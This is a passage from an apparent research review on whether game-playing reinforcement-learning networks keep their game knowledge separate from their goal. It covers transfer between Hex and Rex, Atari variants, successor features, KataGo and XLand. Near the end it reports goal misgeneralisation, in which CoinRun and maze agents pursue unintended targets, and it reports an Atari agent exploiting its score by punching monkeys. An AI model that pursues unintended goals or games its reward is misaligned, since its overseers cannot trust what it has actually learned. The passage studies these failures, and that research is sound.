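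These figures are favourable because McEwan and Thielscher ran more than 60 experiments with different settings, and the table reports networks whose settings suited the new game. They also tested each network only once every 50 rounds, so a network listed at 150 could have reached the threshold at any point after round 100. With 50 games per test, a lucky score could put a network over the threshold early. A tenfold saving is too large for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

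The settings differed in whether the move layer was kept or reset, and in whether the original network was fully or partly trained. As predicted, keeping the old move layer worked better when the games were similar, for example in Connect-5 on a larger board. Resetting it worked better for the inverse versions of Connect-4 and Nim, and for Connect-4 Miss-1, in which a player has to place two pieces together, skip a space and place another.

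A partly trained original network helped with inverse Connect-4 but was a handicap in Connect-5. This suggests that long training on the old goal adds habits that the network later has to unlearn. The 19×19 Hex network doesn't clearly contradict this, even though it had learned little and was a terrible starting point for Rex, because it had also trained on a different board and was weaker than a partly trained network has to be.

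**Changing the board hurt performance more than changing the goal** in some of these experiments. When the Breakthrough board changed to 5×6 or 4×7, the transferred networks did worse than new ones for several hundred rounds. McEwan and Thielscher gave their networks a list of logical facts about the position, and a different board changes the length of that list. They added layers to convert the new list into something like the old one, but this did not work well. The networks of Soemers and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same detectors everywhere on the board. Whether a network transfers better to new dynamics or to a new goal therefore depends partly on its design.

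### Adding one expert with the opposite goal

McEwan and Thielscher also tried learning from several networks. They trained a separate expert on each of several variants of a game, then trained a new network to reproduce the experts' move probabilities, cycling through the experts and spending a set number of rounds on each. The new network played no games against itself at this stage. They then used this *multi-network* player as the starting point for learning a further variant.

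The method beat every other transfer method in 14 of the 16 variants tested. It typically reached the threshold after 50 rounds in variants that one of its experts had played and after 150 in new ones. At Connect-4 Zig Zag, it started out better than a network that had finished training on that game from scratch.

The multi-network player struggled with an inverse goal if none of its experts had played for one. More experts alone did not solve this, but adding an inverse-goal expert improved the results even when the player already had many others. A player trained on several variants of Nim then showed no noticeable negative transfer when the goal was reversed.

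The inverse-goal expert contributed two things, either of which could have prevented the harm, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It exposed the new network to cases where the usual moves are wrong, which should make old preferences easier to change. It also supplied positions that arise when players try to avoid the usual way of winning.

McEwan and Thielscher describe the extra computation the method requires as negligible, about the same as six ordinary rounds of training. This figure applies only if someone has already trained the experts and saved their games. Each expert needs its own training run, so the method saves time overall only if the same experts can be used for many later variants.

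### Why reversing the goal is cheap in one game and costly in another

A network trained on Hex won no games when the goal was reversed, while a Breakthrough network started its new game with an advantage. For more than 600 rounds, it stayed ahead of a network trained from scratch, even with its old move layer in place. Part of this difference comes from the opponents. The Hex network faced a specialist trained for 20 hours on Rex, the reversed game, while the Breakthrough network faced UCT, which plays ordinary Breakthrough badly. A transferred player with modest skill could beat a weak opponent and still lose every game to a specialist.

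How much training an old network saves also depends on how long a new one would take to train. Inverse Breakthrough took 1,500 rounds to learn from scratch, so even a mediocre starting point could save many rounds. The two games in the table that took longest to learn from scratch, Connect-5 and Breakthrough Suicide, also had the largest savings.

The rules of Breakthrough may help explain the rest, because pieces can only move forward. When reaching the far side loses, each move uses up some of the remaining space, and a player wants the opponent to run out of safe moves first. More pieces and better timing could help under both goals, much as a chess player who wants to lose benefits from first gaining control. If so, many moves that were good under the old goal would still be good. McEwan and Thielscher did not compare the moves directly, so this is a guess.

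In Hex, following the old plan causes the loss. A stone that extends a chain towards the far side often helps at Hex but hurts at Rex, and it can't be moved later. Nim lies between these two cases. Its normal and misère versions share most of their best moves, but the one decision that differs, near the end, settles the game. That may be why resetting the move layer helped in Nim, even though little of the strategy had changed.

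Predicting transfer therefore takes more than comparing how similar two sets of rules look. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes games by 428 properties, such as the tiling of the board and whether a connection can end play, and suggests that these could guide transfer. Hex and Rex would probably match on nearly all of them, so a program using these properties to choose a starting network for Rex would pick one trained on Hex. That would be a terrible choice without further training, though a good one if the network were trained for another 20 hours.

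### Changed scores in Atari games

Some Atari cartridges came with variants that change the scoring. Rusu and colleagues used all 72 single-player variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. In ordinary Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of two successive walls while losing as few balls as possible. *Timed Breakout* has the same dynamics, but the player must clear one wall as fast as possible, and the screen shows the time instead of the score. *Breakthru* changes the dynamics, because the ball breaks through bricks without bouncing off them.

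Without further training, the network for ordinary Breakout sometimes did better at Timed Breakout than networks trained on it for 200 million steps. Hitting the ball and clearing bricks serve both goals, so the network's old moves were still useful, and the result doesn't prove that it understood the new goal. Rusu and colleagues were also surprised by how badly the networks trained on Timed Breakout had done. For each variant, they selected the three best networks from a range of settings, so luck plays some part in every comparison.

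The rules for scoring and play had a larger effect on transfer in Breakout than the paddle's width or the player's extra abilities. But the analysis put ordinary Breakout, Timed Breakout and Breakthru in a single category called "rules", so it can't show how much of the effect came from the goal.

Rusu and colleagues explain why even a small change to a game's rewards or physics can affect a whole value function. A value is a sum of expected future rewards. If one brick became worth more points, the value would rise in every earlier position from which the player might hit it. A change in how the ball bounces would alter the value of every position that leads to that bounce. A network that stores only these totals has no separate entry for the brick that someone could correct.

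After 10 million more training steps, the transferred networks usually did better than they had at first and better than new networks trained for the same number of steps. As in the board games, earlier training was often a useful starting point even when the trained network was no longer suited to the game.

### Failures without a new goal

A drop in score after a change of goal doesn't prove that the new goal caused it, because networks can also fail after small changes that leave the goal unchanged. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered 16 Atari games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball. This makes the game no harder for people, but the score of a network trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6. A network trained on the altered version scored 18.1 and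 random play scored −20.1, so the original network's retained share was about 20%.

The same calculation gives 22% for Frostbite with motionless ice floes, 15% for Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, and 75% for Freeway with all the cars in one colour. When the floes in Frostbite stopped moving, the human players' average score rose from about 4,900 to 29,400, while the network's score fell from 313 to 265.

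The Pong network failed because it had been following the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball. It had learned a *shortcut*, a cue that works in training but has no necessary link to the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends these tests to several learning algorithms. Even IMPALA, the deep network that held up best overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 altered games. People improved on 13 of the 15 after at most 15 minutes of practice on each original game. A new goal also leads the player into unfamiliar positions, so if a network like these fails under a new goal, the cause could be a shortcut that stopped working.

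According to the manual for Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while avoiding monkeys and falling coconuts. Delfosse and colleagues found that networks could score 4.5 times as much by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, a trained network's score fell from 1,838 to 0. The network had lost its main source of points, though an observer who thought it had learned to rescue the joey would see a failure to adapt to an easier game. But a network trained from the start on the version without danger also scored 0, so that version was hard to learn by trial and error even without earlier training on the original game.

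Delfosse and colleagues changed the goal in Seaquest, a submarine game in which players score for shooting enemies. They asked a language model to write a reward for rescuing divers, and networks trained with that reward learned to pursue the new goal. They did not switch a network trained on the ordinary score to rescuing divers, so the experiment shows that networks can learn the new goal but not how useful the old skill would have been.

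*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) tested whether skills learned for one goal help with other goals in the same simulated physical world. Agents first played hide-and-seek, learning through self-play to use objects as tools. They were then trained on new tasks, including navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects. On some of these tasks, they learned faster or finished with better scores than agents trained from scratch or agents pretrained with rewards unrelated to hide-and-seek. But the differences were "not drastic", which the researchers took to mean that much of what the agents had learned was entangled and hard to fine-tune.

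## Players trained on many goals at once

McEwan and Thielscher's multi-network player struggled with an inverse goal until they added an expert that had played for such a goal. Other researchers have trained a single player on many goals from the start. Such a player is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that in each game it receives the goal as an input along with the position. It can switch goals without program changes or further training, as long as it can handle the new goal.

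### The goal as an input

An ordinary value function V(s) predicts the payoff from position s under one fixed goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extended it to a *universal value function* V(s, g), which also takes a description of the goal g. For Hex and Rex, g could be a single number, +1 when completing a chain wins and −1 when it loses. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the training routine, in which the trainer draws a goal at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed to the end, shows it to the agent at every step and rewards the agent according to it.

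With only two goals, a network could learn two value functions side by side and gain nothing. Training on many goals is meant to help the network forecast well for goals it was not trained on. To encourage this, Schaul and colleagues arrange the values in a table with a row for each position and a column for each goal. Their method finds a short list of numbers for each row and column, so that combining a row's list with a column's list gives the value in the table. One network then learns to compute the row's list from the position, and another learns to compute the column's list from the goal. For a new goal, the second network computes a new column's list, which immediately gives the player a forecast for every position when combined with the row lists.

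Schaul and colleagues showed that this can work for unseen goals, but the method doesn't guarantee that the new column is right. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) says this approach relies on the network's "interpolation power", its ability to fill in values between the examples it has seen.

### Successor features

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) considered a single agent in a world whose dynamics stay fixed while the reward changes. Each step of a game produces a list of features φ, which in Seaquest could include the number of enemies shot and the number of divers rescued. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, r = φ·w, so the weights w define the goal.

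The value of taking action a in position s and then following policy π is the expected total of future rewards. Writing φ₁ for the features of the next step, φ₂ for those of the step after it, and so on,

Q(s,a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

The weights come outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. The remaining term, ψ, lists the *successor features*, which are the total amounts of each feature that the agent can expect from here on if it follows π. An agent can learn ψ in the same way as a value function, by treating each feature in turn as the reward. It can then evaluate the policy under any new weights with a few multiplications.

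In an invented example, a Seaquest player has learned to shoot enemies and must now steer left or right. Its successor features predict that it will shoot 6 enemies and rescue 1 diver if it goes left, and shoot 2 enemies and rescue 3 divers if it goes right.

| Action now | ψ (enemies, divers) | Shooting counts, w = (1, 0) | Rescues count, w = (0, 1) | Shooting costs points, w = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
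| Left | (6, 1) | **6** | 1 | −6 |
| Right | (2, 3) | 2 | **3** | **−2** |

Changing the weights changes the preferred action, although the player has learned nothing new.

**The forecasts assume the old policy.** The 3 rescues on the right are what this player would achieve if it went back to shooting enemies after its first move. Suppose a second player, trained to rescue divers, could expect 6 rescues by going left and 5 by going right. Left is then the better move for a player that will keep rescuing divers, so choosing by the shooter's forecasts would lead to the wrong move even though they are accurate.

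Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store the successor features of several policies. For each action, the agent computes the value under every stored policy and keeps the highest, then takes the action with the highest result. In the example it would go left for the 6 rescues. They proved that if the forecasts are exact, this rule does at least as well under the new goal as every stored policy. They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible play:

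loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · ‖w − w′‖ + ε)

Here w is the new goal, w′ is the nearest goal the agent has trained on, φ_max is the maximum size of one step's features, and ε is the largest error in the forecasts. The guarantee is useful for goals close to a trained one, but it gives no information about a reversed goal. If the agent has trained only on w and the new goal is −w, the distance between them is 2‖w‖, and the limit on the loss is 4φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ) even with perfect forecasts. That is twice the worst possible loss, because no single reward can exceed φ_max‖w‖ in size, so any two policies differ in value by at most 2φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ).

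In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three kinds of object. The objects' rewards changed at random 250 times, so good objects often became bad ones. An agent using successor features collected more than twice the reward of one that reused old policies in a simpler way, which in turn collected about twice as much as one that learned without transfer. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets also got better at reaching 8 others it had not trained on. However, the researchers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it already had the measurements it needed to reach the other 8.

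**The features must be able to express the goal.** One of the Frostbite goals that Lake and colleagues listed was to beat a friend, but only narrowly, so as not to embarrass them. Putting a weight on points earned can't express that goal, because extra points help until the player is just ahead of the friend and hurt soon after. A designer could add a feature for a narrow win, but the agent would then have to learn to forecast that feature. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the performance guarantees to goals that the features can't express exactly.

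**An opponent changes its play when the goal changes.** If the only feature in Hex is the result, +1 if the player's chain is complete at the end and −1 if the opponent's is, then w = 1 gives Hex and w = −1 gives Rex. Successor features learned from good Hex play would value a Rex position at ψ × (−1), the negated Hex value. A Rex player can't rely on that value because the opponent is now playing Rex too.

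*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to two players who take turns. Each stored ψ belongs to a pair of policies, one per player. The agent assumes the least favourable of the stored pairs and chooses the action whose value is highest after the opponent's most damaging reply. Because of this caution, the paper's stated inequality guarantees only a result no worse than the worst of the stored pairs, whereas Barreto and colleagues' inequality guarantees one no worse than the best.

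One test of the method used a 5×5 grid, where a robber tries to reach an exit and a police officer tries to stop him. The robber succeeded more often and took more efficient routes with this method than with the others it was compared with. The weights determine which of three exits counts, so much of the officer's job stays the same when the task changes. Reversing the goal completely, as in going from Hex to Rex, would be a harder test.

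### KataGo and the value of a bigger win

In the scoring system that the Go program KataGo uses, each player gets a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end, and White gets some extra points, the *komi*, for moving second. Changing the komi changes the payoffs but not the possible games, so each komi sets a different goal in the same game.

Most programs modelled on AlphaZero learned Go with one board size and one set of rules. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, under varying rules about repeated positions and capturing one's own stones. The network receives the rules and the komi as inputs. The komi came from a bell curve centred on 7, with a standard deviation of 1 in most games and 10 in 5% of them. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later training also varied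 the scoring system.

Some of these changes of goal hardly matter. A 19×19 board has 361 points, and usually each belongs to one player at the end, so the score difference before komi is odd. Komi of 5.5 and 6.5 therefore almost always produce the same winner. Raising the komi from 6.5 to 7.5, however, turns every seven-point lead for Black from a win into a loss.

KataGo also values the size of a win. If x is the final margin after komi, its search tries to maximise the average of

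u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network expects when the search begins. The constant c sets the importance of the margin; Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The arctan curve flattens out, so a huge win is worth little more than a large one.

An infallible player that always secures the largest possible margin also wins whenever a win is available, whatever the komi, so the two aims never conflict for such a player. They can conflict when the result is uncertain. In an invented example, KataGo predicts a 2.5-point win for itself on a 19×19 board. A safe move guarantees that result, while a bold move wins by 30.5 points 80% of the time and loses by 9.5 points otherwise.

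| Aim | Safe move | Bold move | Bold move is better if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surest win (chance of winning) | **100%** | 80% | never |
| KataGo's formula with c = 0.4 (average u) | **1.00** | 0.77 | about 90% |
| Largest average margin (points) | 2.5 | **22.5** | 30% |

A player who cares only about the average margin would choose the bold move even if it lost two games in three. KataGo's formula is much closer to maximizing the chance of winning.

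The search needs score forecasts to apply the formula. KataGo's network predicts the probability of every final score, the owner of each point on the board, and the winner. The score probabilities work like successor features with one feature per final score: multiplying each probability by the payoff for that score and adding the results gives the value under any goal that depends only on the score. An operator could change c in the search without changing the network, but the forecasts would still describe games between players who used the old formula, the same limitation ψ has.

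Learning to make these extra predictions helped KataGo win. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions in a shorter training run, the program ended about 190 Elo points weaker and needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach a given strength. He argues that a loss alone doesn't show where the network went wrong, while the ownership prediction shows which region it misjudged. The benefit came from predicting more about each result, so it isn't evidence that playing for several goals makes a program stronger.

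Wu thought that varying the rules, board sizes and komi had only a limited effect on strength, but he did not train a version without the variation to check. Any loss of strength was small enough that KataGo still beat ELF OpenGo, a leading copy of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games after about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu measured its progress on the full board with the komi fixed at 7.5, so the ratings don't measure how well it plays with other komi, such as 30. He included the variation mainly to make KataGo more useful to amateurs analysing their own games.

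### Billions of tasks in XLand

KataGo's goals all concern territory in Go. In 2021 and 2023, DeepMind trained agents on a far wider range. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Each goal combines simple statements from a set of about 200, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid" or "the opponent does not see me". In the tests, a goal had up to three options, each with up to three statements, and a player earned a point for every moment in which all the statements of at least one option were true. These rules allow more than 10^18 goals. The agent had a first-person view of the world and could read its own goal, but it saw neither its reward nor the other players' goals.

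Random tasks were mostly too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training system kept choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. Early in training, it also rewarded the agent for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This stopped the agent from settling into doing nothing and gave it practice at pairs of opposite goals.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. The researchers found that the rest were impossible, for example because the agent had to make an opponent hold an object. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score based on the best agents available, so the figure doesn't show how close it came to perfect play. It could also play Capture the Flag, which was not in its training.

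Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks with one-statement goals and replaced the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost exactly as much on the new goal as it did when it started afresh with its memory wiped. The network's design probably helped, because its memory of what it has seen receives no information about the goal, and a later component uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of that memory. Removing this component lowered scores on the harder test tasks by about 30%. The other players stood still in the switching test, so the experiment did not test the agent against opponents who respond to a new goal.

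The agent failed on some tasks that the researchers designed by hand:

- When the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm, it fell in and could not get out. Its training worlds contained no such traps.
- It could build one ramp to reach a higher floor, but not the several ramps it needed to climb further.
- It did not work out that it could lead another player to a particular floor by walking there, although that player was programmed to follow it.

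The agent learned an easy version of the last task after half an hour of further training. Across the hand-designed tasks chosen for this experiment, it reached 39% of an upper limit on the possible score before further training and 77% after it. A new agent trained for the same half hour reached 9%. So training on many goals gave the agent a large head start, but a little specialisation still roughly doubled its score.

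**AdA often faced hidden rules.** *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet, such as two objects vanishing and a third appearing, and often hid these rules from the agent, AdA. AdA could try each task several times and remember earlier attempts, without any change to its network. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

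AdA still received its goal as an input, so these results mainly concern adapting to new dynamics. Variety in training also helped. Agents that could draw on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents limited to 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same random generator as the training tasks. AdA failed on a hand-designed task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The researchers note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. A simpler grid version of XLand is still used, for example in *ARM-FM* (2025).

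### Behavioural foundation models

More recent work drops training goals altogether. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *behavioural foundation model* as a model that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward in a given world, with little or no extra computation. It trains on records of actions and what happened after them, with no rewards.

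The method extends successor features by treating each state of the world as a feature of its own. For a policy π, let M(s, s⁺) be the expected number of future visits to state s⁺ starting from s, with later visits counting for less. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the value of the policy under any reward r is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s⁺) · r(s⁺)

where the sum runs over all states. For a small game of Nim, M would fit in a table. In larger worlds a network approximates it with short lists of numbers, and it does so for a whole range of policies, each with its own label z. To set a new goal, a user gives the rewards for a sample of states. The model fits a weighted sum of its learned features to those rewards, takes the label z from the weights and follows the matching policy. The *Unified Framework* doesn't count further training or planning as zero-shot,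 because either could create behaviour that the model had not already learned.

This approach separates learning about the world from learning a goal more fully than XLand does, but the resulting policies are often not the best ones. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) improved four such methods by 10–40% on navigation and movement tasks, using a few tens of practice episodes to search for a label z that selected a better policy from those the model already had. Much of the shortfall therefore came from picking the wrong policy for the goal.

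*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains one way this happens. The usual fitting method minimises the average squared error over the sampled states, so it can get the few most valuable states wrong. Suppose 2 of 1,000 sampled positions are wins worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A fit that gives every position a value of 0 has an average squared error of only 0.002, even though it doesn't distinguish wins from other positions. Most board games have this kind of reward, with none until the result.

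The range of possible goals also has limits. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) claims good policies only for "a broad family of reward functions", which the learned features must be able to approximate. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that users often can't supply rewards for a sample of states in advance. If the agent can learn the reward only by acting, as when a person gives feedback, it has to explore first. Bagot and colleagues use the model's own policies to explore. All of these methods also assume fixed dynamics, so they don't account for an opponent who responds to a change of goal.

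### Separation or interpolation

Agents trained on many goals can pursue new ones immediately, which the Hex network could not do. One explanation is that they have learned how their world works and can apply that knowledge to any goal. Another is that the new goals are so similar to the trained ones that a blend of old behaviours is good enough. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* similarly distinguishes two things tasks can have in common, similar solutions and shared dynamics, and combines methods that exploit each.

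The XLand agent had played about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it can't have memorised a behaviour for each goal and must have learned parts that it could recombine. But its new goals were mostly new combinations of familiar statements. The researchers partly attribute its skill at hide-and-seek to this familiarity. It never played the full game in training, but its goal had often been to see another player who was pursuing a different goal.

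Their study of the network's inner activity also counts against a complete separation. They found clear signs of whether a statement was true if it belonged to the option the agent was pursuing, but not if it belonged to another option. The agent seemed to track mainly what mattered to its current plan. Their method grouped similar patterns of activity, so it could have missed information stored in a less obvious form.

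A stricter test would leave out a whole type of goal. A trainer could remove every goal containing the word "not" from XLand and then ask the agent to keep two objects apart, or train KataGo with a komi between 5 and 9 and then test it with a komi of 40. If the agent had separated its knowledge of the world from its goals, it should do nearly as well as one trained on the full range. The closest evidence is that McEwan and Thielscher's players had trouble without an inverse-goal expert. This favours the view that agents interpolate between their training goals, at least for small networks that learned by copying a few experts. A theorem in the next section shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, but it can still fail to use that model for a goal unlike any in its training.

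## Whether a trained network holds its knowledge of the game apart from its goal

The tests so far changed a player's goal and measured how well it then played. Researchers have also studied the question more directly, either by proving what a player must know to reach a certain level of competence or by editing trained networks to find which parts control the goal.

### What a player of many goals must know

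Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This *world model* is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, for every s, a and s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

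A goal in the theorem is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose a program plays a fixed opponent who answers a certain move with a capture 30% of the time. The program must reach the same position and play that move ten times, over as many games as it needs. With its first action, it must also commit to one of two ways to succeed, either that the opponent captures at most r times or that the opponent captures more than r times. An observer can therefore see which it has chosen.

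| r | Chance of at most r captures | Chance of more than r captures | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

A perfect program makes a different choice at r = 3 than at r = 2. An observer who knew nothing else about the opponent could work out from this that the chance of a capture is between about 26% and 35%. More repetitions would narrow the range.

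An imperfect program might change its choice in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. If δ is 0.4, the program could wrongly choose "at most 2", because 38% is just over 60% of the best possible value, 62%. Any other wrong choice would violate the assumption about its competence.

In general, the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

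Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent's success rate is only half of the best possible. If it achieves this rate for goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.09, and for goals of depth 10,001, it is at most 0.009. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

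**Immediate goals require no such model.** An agent whose goals all concern only the next state needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can infer even a rough range for the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the theorem requires δ to be below one half. This is because, in the example with captures, a program that tossed a coin to choose between the two options would succeed half the time whatever the opponent's habits, so it would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about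 the opponent.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent has to handle. In the theorem's formal language, "at most three captures in ten" is a list of 176 sequences, one for each order in which the captures could come. Cifuentes proved that goals made of only two sequences are enough.

Board games don't fit the theorem neatly. A Hex player can return to an earlier position only by starting a new game. The opponent also has to count as part of the environment, as in the theorem about power-seeking, so its play can't depend on the agent's goal.

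More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent is competent at many goals. The Hex network that Soemers and colleagues transferred to Rex had learned one goal and had no input for specifying another, so nobody could have offered it these choices. The theorem therefore does not show how much such a network knows about the game beyond what its own goal requires.

Even if an agent meets the conditions, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. An engineer could extract the model and give it to a search program with a new goal, but the agent itself might have no way to pursue that goal.

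### What a model learned for one goal can leave out

A player with a single goal may need to know much less. A world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of an environment, and different models can keep different parts of it (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed *value equivalence* as a standard for what a model has to keep. In the simplest version, a model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them, even if it doesn't predict what the next position looks like.

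Nim shows how such a model could fail after a change of goal. In normal Nim, the player to move loses both with two heaps of one object and with two heaps of two. A model that only had to predict the result of perfect play could treat these positions as the same. In misère Nim, the player to move wins the first position and loses the second, so a misère player would need a distinction that the model no longer represented.

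MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of this kind. Its search replaces the real rules that AlphaZero uses with three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward for a move and the next hidden state.
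- (**p**ᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives the move probabilities and the value.

Training adjusts MuZero so that its predicted rewards, move probabilities and values match targets taken from real games and from the search. It doesn't require the hidden states to match real positions. MuZero has no separate scoring rule that a programmer could edit, because its dynamics function, g, predicts the reward and the next hidden state together.

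In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well this model works for policies other than MuZero's own. They trained 80 agents across three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. From each sampled position, they compared the model's predicted reward with the real reward for every possible sequence of four or eight moves. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the agent's later, better policies.

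He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support planning from scratch. They removed the learned move probabilities that normally guide the search and replaced the value forecasts with random play inside the model. In the pole task, the search still worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. In the other two tasks, it failed completely. The failure in Breakout may not be entirely due to the model, because removing the move probabilities hurt a search with the real rules at least as much.

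None of these experiments changed the reward. But a new goal often requires moves that the old policy rarely made, and MuZero's model was least accurate for such moves. A MuZero-type Hex player would therefore probably be harder to switch to Rex than an AlphaZero-type player, whose search would at least follow the real rules.

Value equivalence may not have caused the errors. MuZero also had little data on the moves it rarely played, and a model trained to predict the whole screen would have had the same gap. He et al. suggest comparing the two kinds of model but did not do so.

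### Skill that carries over to the wrong target

A network can also keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing a goal its trainers did not intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still get past the obstacles in new levels, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

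They found the same problem in a maze, where they rewarded a network for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand 5×5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right-hand corner split. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In many of the others, it headed for the corner.

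Mini and colleagues could predict with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes to them separated. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they allowed for the length of the path through the maze. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

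These results show that good performance in training doesn't determine which target an agent has learned. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same moves in every training level, so the reward didn't favour either target. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring goals from behaviour applies here too, because watching the agent in the training levels could not have revealed which target it had learned.

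The results are weaker evidence that skill and goal are separate inside the network. Jumping over obstacles served both possible targets, so the agent had practised everything it needed for the unintended one. The experiment never required it to pursue a target that conflicted with its training, such as avoiding the coin. Habits such as "keep going right" and "jump at a gap" would also produce the behaviour observed in CoinRun, without any separate part of the network representing a goal.

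### Moving the target inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues looked for a part of the maze network that holds the goal separately from knowledge of the game. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels had high values at the location of the cheese.

To check that the network used this information, they replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point where the routes separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A rate of 100% could not be expected in the first case, because a new cheese location often calls for the same next step. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some information about other things.

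The researchers then set just one of 32,768 activations, in one of the channels, to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This *retargeting* required no further training.

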